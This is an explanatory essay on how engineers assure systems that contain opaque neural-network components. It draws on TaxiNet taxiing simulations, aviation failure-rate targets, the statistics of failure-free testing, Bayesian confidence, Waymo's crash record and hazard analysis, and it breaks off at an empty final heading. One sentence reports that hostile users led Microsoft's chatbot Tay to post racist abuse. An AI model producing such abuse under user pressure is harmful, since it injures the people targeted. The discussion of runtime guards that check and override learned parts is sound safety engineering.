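# Engineering assurance for systems with parts nobody can explain

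## What does it mean to assure a system that contains an unexplained part?

Assurance means justifying, with evidence and argument, a claim that a system's harmful failures will be absent or rarer than a stated bound. Engineers developed it for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, where somebody could explain how each critical part worked. Trained neural networks are different. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs match a collection of examples, and nobody can derive from those numbers how the network will respond to an input unlike the examples. An unexplained component is a part like this, whose behaviour people know only from observation.

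TaxiNet, an experimental aircraft-taxiing system, shows the difficulty on a small scale. Boeing developed it for a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. A camera on the right wing films the runway ahead. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset from the centreline and its heading angle, and a conventional controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) analyses a closely related system for a Cessna 208B rolling at 5 metres per second. Its controller calculates the steering angle with a single formula, −0.74 times the offset minus 0.44 times the heading angle, so an engineer can work out its response to any pair of estimates by hand. The network is much harder to understand. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes one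 for the same task with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, and an engineer would learn almost nothing from reading through them.

Boeing's main requirement was that TaxiNet keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested an early version in more than 4,000 simulated runs of 30 seconds each, varying the weather, time of day and starting position (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020). Some runs started as far as 8 metres off the centreline, so the team gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there afterwards. The aircraft met this requirement in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. TaxiNet performed poorly in early morning light, at a point where a crossing runway hid the markings, and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's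 shadow moved across the image. The team then replayed failing cases with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every replayed run met the requirement, so the network was responsible for all the failures.

Retraining on a wider variety of images helped a great deal. The best general-purpose retrained version met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, though it still handled the runway crossing badly. The designer now has a much better network but still cannot give a justified estimate of how often the aircraft will leave the pavement in service.

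### Faults, errors and failures

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two long-standing researchers in software assurance, set out the field's standard terms in a technical report, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is a departure of the system from required behaviour. In TaxiNet, the fault lies somewhere in the trained numbers that tie a shadow to a false offset. The error is the false offset itself, which the computer holds as if it were true. The failure comes when the aircraft drifts past 1.5 metres. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, such as an aircraft rolling fast towards the runway's edge. (Usage varies: in US aviation guidance an "error" is a mistake by a person, including a designer.)

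Opacity is only one reason an engineer may not know what a system will do. A system can also fail while every part meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car whose planner correctly calculates that a manoeuvre is safe, but whose emergency brake has a more sensitive trigger and is likely to activate anyway. This is emergent behaviour, which comes from interactions among parts. Even a perfect explanation of each part would not be enough to predict it, because the engineer would also need to understand how the parts behave together and in their surroundings.

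A different problem is that knowledge about a system goes out of date when the system changes. The 4,000 runs on the first TaxiNet are not evidence about the retrained one, and Fremont and colleagues had to run their tests again. US guidance expects the safety analysis to be at least reviewed again for any modification to a certified airplane, which is workable when modifications come one at a time and people have time to study them. But an adaptive component, whose behaviour changes after approval through learning in service, updates or retained memory, may change faster than people can study it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and within a day of its release hostile users had made it post racist abuse.

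### Explaining a part and bounding its effects

Explaining why a part behaves as it does need not bound its effects, though people often treat it as if it did. Bounding a part's effects means showing that, whatever the part does, the system stays inside some safe region or causes harm at no more than a given rate.

*VeriX* (2022) is a method for finding the pixels on which a network's output depends. Applied to a taxiing network, it mainly picked out the centreline, as an engineer would hope. But it explains one image at a time, and sensible explanations for fifty images do not give a failure rate for a year of morning taxiing. The shadow diagnosis has the same limit. It showed that the afternoon fluctuations vanished when the simulator stopped drawing shadows, which convincingly explained one class of failure but did not establish how many other classes there were.

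Bounds without explanations are just as common. An operator who doesn't know why a learned autopilot turns left can still confine an unmanned aircraft to a block of airspace with an ordinary navigation system that takes over at the boundary. Nuclear plants have long worked this way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that protection there rests on limits to pressure, temperature, neutron flux and flow, and does not require detailed sensing of the core. A bound can also be statistical. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models TaxiNet's camera and network together and calculates the probability that the aircraft ever reaches an error state. The accuracy of that probability depends on how well the model matches the images the aircraft will meet.

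Explanation still matters because engineers have traditionally relied on it to put a bound on how often a system fails. They examine a design they understand, become confident that it contains few or no faults, and infer that failures will be rare. They can't make that inference about an unexplained component, and it is an open question whether anything else can support as tight a bound.

### How rare is rare enough

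The required bound depends on the harm a failure could cause. For systems that run continuously, engineers state the bound as a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. For systems that act only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown, they use the probability of failure on demand.

The best-known target comes from civil aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) says that a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur in the whole operating life of all airplanes of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes. The upper end is 1.5 × 10⁹ hours, so the failure rate must stay below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour to keep the expected number of failures below one. At the lower end, the limit is ten times looser. The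 usual round figure is therefore 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

Historically, regulators derived the number differently. According to the FAA, British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred different catastrophic failure conditions, divided the allowance equally among them, and got 10⁻⁹ for each. The agreement between the two derivations is a little deceptive, because a hundred conditions exactly at the limit would add up to about 150 catastrophic failures over 1.5 billion hours, too many to call unanticipated. The FAA also does not rely on the number alone. It allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable, and does not accept a calculated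 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience shows that the condition can occur.

Less severe harms have looser targets. CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024) sets the minimum severity for an aircraft running off a runway or taxiway according to its speed. The Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities agreed on this practice. The table combines these minimum severities with the FAA's allowed rates.

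| Severity | Allowed probability per flight hour | Speed on leaving the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Major | about 10⁻⁵ or less | up to 30 knots |
| Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ or less | above 30 and up to 60 knots |
| Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ or less | above 60 knots |

The authorities insist that speed alone must never settle the classification. Still, the table would put the target at 10⁻⁵ or stricter for an airliner taxiing at five metres per second, about 10 knots. If the same network, with the same parameters, steered the take-off run, the target would be ten thousand times stricter. The target depends on the whole system and how it is used, which is why the FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but not software by itself.

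Even the loosest of these figures, 10⁻⁵ per hour, is nearly five orders of magnitude below the rate in the simulations, where leaving the runway in 0.6% of 30-second runs works out at roughly 0.7 departures per hour. Normal taxiing should go better, because the runs began from deliberately awkward positions. Real-world experience is also thin. A rate of 10⁻⁵ means one failure in 100,000 hours, and Airbus's research subsidiary UpNext finished a three-year trial of AI-assisted ground operations in 2026 with 500 hours on the tarmac, according to *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026).

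Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that, roughly, 10⁻³ calls for weak assurance, 10⁻⁶ for modest and 10⁻⁹ for strong. For one machine running day and night, these rates correspond to a failure every six weeks, every 114 years and every 114,000 years. Learned parts in aviation are now at about the middle of this scale. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have fitted machine learning into conventional certification processes for a few uses, such as classifying runway signs, up to level C on aviation's five-level scale of rigour. Level C normally applies to major failure conditions. Above level C, the standard verification methods are insufficient, and testing alone cannot fill the gap because the strictest targets would need more failure-free hours than anyone can run.

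### Two views of the learned part

Classical engineering has three strategies for keeping failures within such bounds. Fault avoidance means building the system so carefully that it has no faults. Fault tolerance means correcting errors before they become failures. Recovery, which Bloomfield and Rushby call failure management and resilience, means steering failures towards safe outcomes and repairing the damage afterwards. For example, a faulty train halts and leaves service, or a railway revises its signalling after a crash. For a taxiing aircraft, avoidance would mean building a network with no shadow defect, tolerance would mean using a cross-check to discard a false offset, and recovery would mean stopping on the pavement and calling for a tug.

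Commercial aviation relies mainly on avoidance. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that systems with learned parts cannot do the same, because avoidance requires an understanding of those parts that nobody has. These systems must then rely mostly on tolerance, which works only where the requirements are definite enough to make errors recognisable. Recovery suits cases where people can accept some failures and learn from them, but it offers little against irreversible harm.

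This leads them to what they call the dependability view, in which engineers trust the learned part as little as possible and guard it with a simpler component that checks it while it runs and overrides it when necessary. Engineers have handled bought-in software of uncertain origin in much the same way for years. Aviation's record also supports this view. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that missed a hazard, as in the 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Verification is thus the most reliable step, but it is one of the steps that no longer work when a system contains a learned part. Adding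 a conventionally built guard makes verification possible again.

The trustworthiness view seeks assurance of the learned part itself, through careful training, analysis, testing and internal restrictions. Bloomfield and Rushby, who named this view, are critics of it, so their account is not neutral, but their report contains much of the case for it. A guard needs accurate information about the system's surroundings. Every TaxiNet failure began in perception, and a guard that relied on the same false offset would allow the same wrong turn. A guard that avoids machine learning may detect so little that it can only brake hard, and may do so too often. Guarding a general-purpose language model is harder still, because it may be difficult even to specify what a correct output is. Work on the learned part can also reduce failures, as when retraining cut TaxiNet's runway departures fifteenfold.

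A fifteenfold improvement, however, is a little over one order of magnitude, and a strict target may require seven or eight more. The weakness of the trustworthiness view as it stands is that it can be used to show improvement much more easily than to show a bound. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) goes further. It calls the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and argues that engineers should work instead on the difficult but manageable problem of using AI safely. This is persuasive for a taxiing aircraft, which has a measurable requirement and can stop. It is less persuasive for a system in which AI does nearly all the work, where, as Bloomfield and Rushby concede, the checker will probably be AI as well.

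In practice the two views are ends of a spectrum, and a system's place on it depends on how much its safety argument relies on the learned part. Suppose the target is at most 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. If we accept that the network produces a dangerous command no more than once in a thousand hours, the guard can miss at most one such command in a million. If we assume a dangerous command every hour, the guard can miss at most one in a billion. This calculation holds only if the guard's miss rate is that low in the same situations that cause the network to fail.

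Recent work on aircraft taxiing falls between these extremes. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (Prince, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomous taxiing as still unsolved and proposes a camera-based backup for satellite navigation. A neural network labels the pavement and its markings, and a conventional statistical filter compares the result with an airport map to estimate the aircraft's position. Over 60 simulated journeys, the median sideways error was 7 centimetres. The system also reports its uncertainty, which the team adjusted so that a region with a stated 90% chance of containing the aircraft does contain it about 90% of the time. Another component can use this to decide when to stop relying on the estimate, so the safety argument rests partly on the network and partly on the components around it.

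## Can a good track record replace an explanation?

Engineers have always worked with some materials and physical effects that they understood poorly. Builders used timber, iron and rope for centuries before anyone could calculate their strength from their internal structure. They tested samples and applied a safety factor, the ratio of the load that breaks a part to the load they allow on it. If sample ropes break at about ten tonnes, a builder using a factor of five puts no more than two tonnes on any rope of that kind.

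Testing a structure above its working load is informative because strength varies in an orderly way. A rope that holds eight tonnes will also hold two, so one test covers every smaller load, and a slightly thinner rope is only slightly weaker. The margin between the test load and the working load allows for things the builder doesn't know about, such as hidden flaws. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) identifies two conditions for this reasoning. The behaviour must be continuous, and engineers must be able to identify a stress, such as load or temperature, and raise it well above its normal level in a test. Even structures don't always behave in such an orderly way. Reinforcing one part of a frame can shift the strain to another part that wasn't designed to bear it.

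Software meets neither condition. A program that handles 1,000 and 1,002 correctly may crash at 1,001, because one comparison in the code sends that value down a different path. Its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of any one thing, so a designer can't guard against them by over-engineering. Heavy traffic stresses an operating system in a sense, but nobody knows exactly how load affects its behaviour, and Littlewood and Strigini regard "stress testing" mainly as a way of finding bugs.

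Most neural networks are mathematically continuous, so a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. But that change may have to be far smaller than the differences a network meets in service. Researchers have known since 2013 that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it. Engineers also have no obvious scale of severity along which to add a margin. TaxiNet, the experimental taxiing system, went wrong on clear afternoons, which few engineers would have listed as a harsh condition.

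When a small change in input can cause a large change in a system's behavior, engineers can infer little about other cases from one successful test. They then have to estimate statistically how often the system fails, by testing it on a random sample of the cases it will meet.

### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

Suppose a system fails on each demand with an unknown probability p, independently of other demands. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, an engineer can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of p that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The upper bound on p is therefore the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p, so np ≈ 3.0 and the bound is about 3/n.

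To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. For systems that run continuously, they count hours instead, and a claim of at most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the 3,000 trials to about 4,600. At 95% confidence, a single failure during the test increases the 3,000 to about 4,700, provided that nobody changes the program afterwards. If somebody fixes it, the count should start again, because the fix may have introduced a new fault.

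The 95% means that a system with a true p of 10⁻³ would pass 3,000 trials only one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this system is better than 10⁻³, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test. Littlewood and Strigini therefore prefer a Bayesian analysis, in which an observer gives weights to the possible failure rates before the test (the prior distribution) and uses the test result to revise them.

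Take an observer who has no idea of the failure rate λ and gives every value equal weight. A clean run of t₀ hours has probability exp(−λt₀) at rate λ, so the observer scales down the weight on each rate by that factor. The revised distribution is t₀ exp(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours, exp(−λt), over this distribution gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

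So after t₀ hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another t₀ failure-free hours and a 9% chance of another 10t₀. At 95% confidence, the forecast can cover only the next t₀/19 hours, or about 53 hours after 1,000 without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that few observers are this ignorant. So they asked what an observer would have to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer had to start with a figure of 46%, so the test raised the estimate by only four percentage points.

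Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same year. They took a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter per hour than the usual aviation figure. A system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

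Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could fix faults as they found them and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

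Small or slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system takes one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same extreme target takes only 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues from work at a British defence laboratory that many embedded programs are small enough for millions of automated tests. A program that takes three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and an ordinary 32-core computer could try them all within a day. Camera images have far too many possible values to test this way, since even an image of 100 grey pixels has around 10²⁴⁰. Ashmore also considers real-time software a hard case, because the requirement there becomes millions of hours.

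The limit on testing therefore depends on cost and on the particular system. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier paper and complain that readers credited them with a fixed numerical ceiling, such as 10⁻⁴, that they never proposed. They add that cheap simulation has made very long tests feasible, but that the doubt is now about whether the simulator is faithful and whether the software that checks the results is correct.

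### What prior confidence adds

Three billion hours of testing is out of reach, so confidence in an airliner's software rests partly on what engineers believe before any test. Those who have examined the design believe it probably contains no dangerous fault.

*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) shows why the belief that software has no dangerous faults is so valuable. Its example is an airliner type that makes 3.6 million flights over its life. If the software fails dangerously once in ten million flights, the fleet has only a 70% chance of avoiding such a failure. But a 90% probability that the software has no dangerous faults gives at least a 90% chance over any number of flights, because software without such faults never fails dangerously. For a nuclear protection system that has to act 60 times in 30 years, a failure probability of 10⁻³ each time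 gives a 94% chance of no failures, so ordinary testing may be enough.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two kinds of evidence without asking an expert for a full prior distribution, which no expert can reliably supply. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the general recipe: take every prior that fits the available evidence, update each one, and use the worst result. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, work out the case in which the assessor states only P, the probability that the software has no faults. They prove that the worst prior puts all the remaining weight on a single failure probability q. After n clean trials, the chance of surviving m more is then

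[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ],

and the assessor uses whichever q makes this smallest.

The worst q lies between the extremes, because a program that always fails would fail the first trial and one that almost never fails would do little harm. With P = 0.95 and m = 10n, the worst case is a program that fails about once in every 4n trials. Such a program has a 78% chance of passing the n test trials but only a 9% chance of passing the next 10n. Substituting this failure rate into the formula gives (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.069) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.784), or about 0.964. The table gives results for other starting points, with the uniform prior for comparison.

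| Belief before testing | Confidence in n more clean trials | Confidence in 10n more |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior on the failure rate | 50% | 9% |
| 50% chance of no faults | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 90% chance of no faults | at least 97% | at least 93% |
| 95% chance of no faults | at least 99% | at least 96% |

Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as a tenfold multiplier, meaning that n clean hours on a well-assured system justify expecting 10n more. This slightly overstates what the testing contributes. Before any tests, an assessor with 95% confidence that the system had no faults would have given it at least a 95% chance of surviving any period, so the clean hours added only 1.4 percentage points. They do more to limit how bad the system could be if it does have a fault. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the first Ariane 5 rocket flew with a guidance fault that was certain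 to destroy it and that one realistic test would have revealed.

The argument thus depends on where the 95% comes from. It could come from the developer's past record, but this accumulates slowly. Littlewood and Strigini show that, starting from ignorance, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project succeeds. A developer would need 18 fault-free products in a row to reach 95%, and nobody can be sure that the earlier products were fault-free. Expert judgement is not obviously better. Strigini and Povyakalo note that weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well because they soon learn whether they were right, whereas specialists in critical software see few products and may never learn a product's true failure rate. Prior confidence can also be badly misplaced. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and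 Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

Bertolino and Strigini think P, the probability that a program has no faults, could plausibly exceed 90% for a very simple program, such as a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a threshold, or where a proof rules out one particular kind of failure. A typical neural network fits neither case. TaxiNet still left the runway in simulation after retraining, so P is zero for its network, and the worst-case formula gives no confidence however many trials the network completes without failure. The method that keeps the amount of testing practical for conventional software therefore depends on knowledge that nobody has about an unexplained component. The method could still apply to a simple guard around the component.

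### Building up confidence in stages

A new aircraft type flies fewer than a billion hours in its first year, so engineers may be able to build the case for its safety in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. Engineers test enough to justify a short period of limited use, then count that period as further evidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, treat this as a way to roll out a new type of system while keeping the risk of mishaps acceptable.

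For example, 95% prior confidence and 10,000 failure-free test hours give at least 96% confidence that the next 100,000 hours, which might be the fleet's first year, will also be failure-free. If they are, the record grows to 110,000 hours and supports another 1.1 million. Five such stages bring the total to 1.6 billion hours. The risks at every stage come from the same doubt about whether the software has a fault, so they don't accumulate as independent risks would. At the outset, the chance of completing all five stages without a failure is at least 95%.

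Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects that this exposes early users to more risk. The figures support his objection. In the first stage, the worst-case chance of a failure is 3.6% over 100,000 hours, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is hundreds of times the aviation target. By the fifth stage, the worst-case chance for the same software has fallen to about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, because much more is known about it than when the first users relied on it.

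Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early users bear more risk. They argue that this is ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable, and that later experience lowers the estimate further. They report that Koopman accepts bootstrapping as sound when it starts from justified prior confidence, but his own position seems less accommodating. He argues that even bootstrapping from software believed to be "probably perfect" exposes road users to undue risk, and would prefer to base wider deployment on the whole safety argument. The reply to him is most convincing when the people at risk have agreed to the risk, as with test pilots but not pedestrians. It also depends completely on the prior, because under a uniform prior the same 10,000 failure-free hours would justify only 9% confidence in the first year.

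A non-catastrophic failure in service need not end the process. Commercial aviation investigates incidents and corrects the faults that caused them across the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Peter Bishop in which, under plausible assumptions, correcting faults this way greatly improves long-run safety, even if aircraft keep flying until they are repaired and the repairs are sometimes imperfect.

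### Service history and slow change

Airliners also benefit from the service records of earlier airliners. The sociologist John Downer argues that these records are the main reason anyone can know how reliable airliners are, because tests and calculations alone could not have established such low failure rates. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so a new model resembles aircraft that have already flown for many millions of hours, and investigators learn from accidents.

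Littlewood and Strigini describe how the inference works in conventional engineering. Designers find the parts that failed most often in the old product and redesign only those. They show by ordinary testing that the new parts are better, then use a simple model of how the parts fit together to show that the whole has improved. If each version stays in service long enough to build a convincing record, a series of small steps can lead from ordinary reliability to very high reliability.

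An old version's track record is poor evidence about a new version if a small change to one part can have a large effect elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini report that developers of some large software systems eventually reached a point where another fix was as likely to make the system worse as better. American telephone switches had reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, which engineers traced to a recent software update. Neural networks are an extreme case because retraining can change all of a network's parameters at once, which may leave no unchanged part to which the old record still applies.

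### The conditions behind the numbers

All these calculations assume that the trials represent the conditions of use. Testers must draw trials at random from the operational profile, which is the set of situations the system will meet and how often it will meet each one. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that using the system "randomly" does not achieve this. A good record in one setting may mean little in another. Ariane 5's guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket accelerated differently, which produced a value too large for the program to convert.

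Testers also need a correct way to decide whether each test failed, usually called a test oracle. This can be the hardest part to build. In Ashmore's experiments, a computer core could run the program about a million times a second, but only 320 times a second when it also had to check the answers, even with a formal specification to check them against. Nobody has a complete specification of good driving. If the oracle misses one kind of failure in every trial, running more trials will not reveal it.

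The trials must also be independent, or the assessor must at least know how they are related. An engineer learns less from a thousand laps of the same track than from a thousand different journeys. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the trials may be correlated and the prior evidence is weak, a conservative assessor can become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate. This can happen because a system slightly worse than required, whose successes come in long streaks, may be more likely to produce an unbroken record than a good system whose trials are independent.

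Finally, a track record is a guide to future performance only if the future resembles the past. This condition can fail if memory fills up over months of running, attackers discover a weakness, or the system's surroundings change. It also fails if a component changes after testing or behaves differently under test.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the largest attempt so far to build a public safety record for a system that depends on learned parts. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Showing a rate of about 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 miles per hour (Strigini, 2021). The 3/n rule gives this distance when applied to the American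 rate of a little over ten deaths per billion miles.

At the time, that distance seemed far beyond any test programme. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
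|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be chance. These are the company's own figures, though it takes the crash counts from reports that federal rules require. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

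On deaths alone, the evidence is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles, with about a one-in-five chance of one or none. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. The 275-million-mile calculation also assumes that no deaths occur, so it depends on which deaths are counted. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame but mixes the car's failures with other people's.

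Inferring the death rate from the serious-injury rate is reasonable if driverless cars crash in much the same ways as people do, only less often, but they may crash differently. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a case in San Francisco in which a human driver knocked a pedestrian under a robotaxi from Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, and the robotaxi then dragged the victim for several yards. An attentive human driver would probably have stopped. If rare failures of this kind account for a large share of the deaths that driverless cars cause, measuring the rate of ordinary crashes will not reveal them.

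The record also covers a limited range of conditions. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and includes only cities without appreciable snowfall. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds from regulators' data that the company's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. This means fewer people are on board to be hurt, but it probably explains only a small part of the difference in injuries, because the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

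Even matching human drivers may not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public might insist on cars that are a hundred or a thousand times safer. Demonstrating a hundredfold improvement would require about 27.5 billion miles without a death. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at just over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, the demonstration would take more than a century. A larger fleet would shorten this, but the software would have changed many times before it was complete.

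Waymo's driving software has already changed many times. The company's total mileage combines successive releases because each one alone has driven too few miles to support firm conclusions. Waymo says it relies on a separate safety case to decide whether a new release is ready, and uses the crash record to check that process afterwards. The record is therefore better evidence about how Waymo develops software than about the version now on the road.

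A fault that regulators consider serious enough to investigate may not appear in crash figures. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing, and the company issued a software fix, which it said was fully deployed by 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

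## Can failures that arise from interactions be found in advance?

A track record covers only situations that have already come up, so engineers also use hazard analysis to work out how a system could cause harm before anyone uses it. The traditional methods look for parts that might fail. In a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineer lists the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences up through the system. In a fault tree, the engineer starts from an unwanted event, such as a loss of braking, and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), this approach requires that parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, and not affect each other through feedback loops.

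Some of their examples break these conditions in ordinary ways. A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the device and the ferry both worked as intended, but the ferry's movement triggered the device, and the cars were stuck on board until tow trucks arrived.

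The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 for a similar reason. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors normally also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. Engineers had made the software start earlier than it was supposed to, to spread the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. An analysis that starts from failed parts can't find a problem like this, because no part failed.

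### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and concluded that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. He blamed two properties, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part rapidly affects many others. In a system with both properties, small failures can combine and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called this a "normal accident" because it follows from the nature of the system, even if it is rare.

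Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, limits the term to cases where everyone tries hard to be safe, which excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima. Fukushima's operator had admitted to ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Bloomfield and Rushby, by contrast, count both disasters among failures caused by interactions. Perrow's definition makes his theory hard to test, because an accident stops counting once investigators find that somebody ignored a warning, which they often do.

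Perrow thought society should abandon any potentially catastrophic system that designers could not break into separate modules. He thought adding safety devices would not solve the problem because they make a system more complex. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature at the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues find this argument about redundancy compelling but object that engineers have other options, such as replacing a dangerous material or removing connections between parts. Perrow also recommended modules, so they disagree mostly about how often designers can simplify a system without losing what people want from it.

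Researchers who studied organisations with good safety records were more optimistic. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe US Navy aircraft carriers, which operated reliably even though almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months. They attribute much of this reliability to constant training. The risks were visibly higher on one ship that lost two weeks of preparation to budget cuts. They also found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and faced no penalty for being wrong.

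Dulac and colleagues answer that these organisations are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, strictly limits handovers between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its flights. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original research covered units such as flight operations, which may not be typical of the whole organisation.

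The practices of high-reliability organisations are also harder to apply to an unexplained component. Researchers reported that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", and nobody knows that much about a large neural network. Letting anyone call a halt is easier to transfer, provided that stopping is safe, as it usually is for a taxiing aircraft.

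### Safety as a control problem

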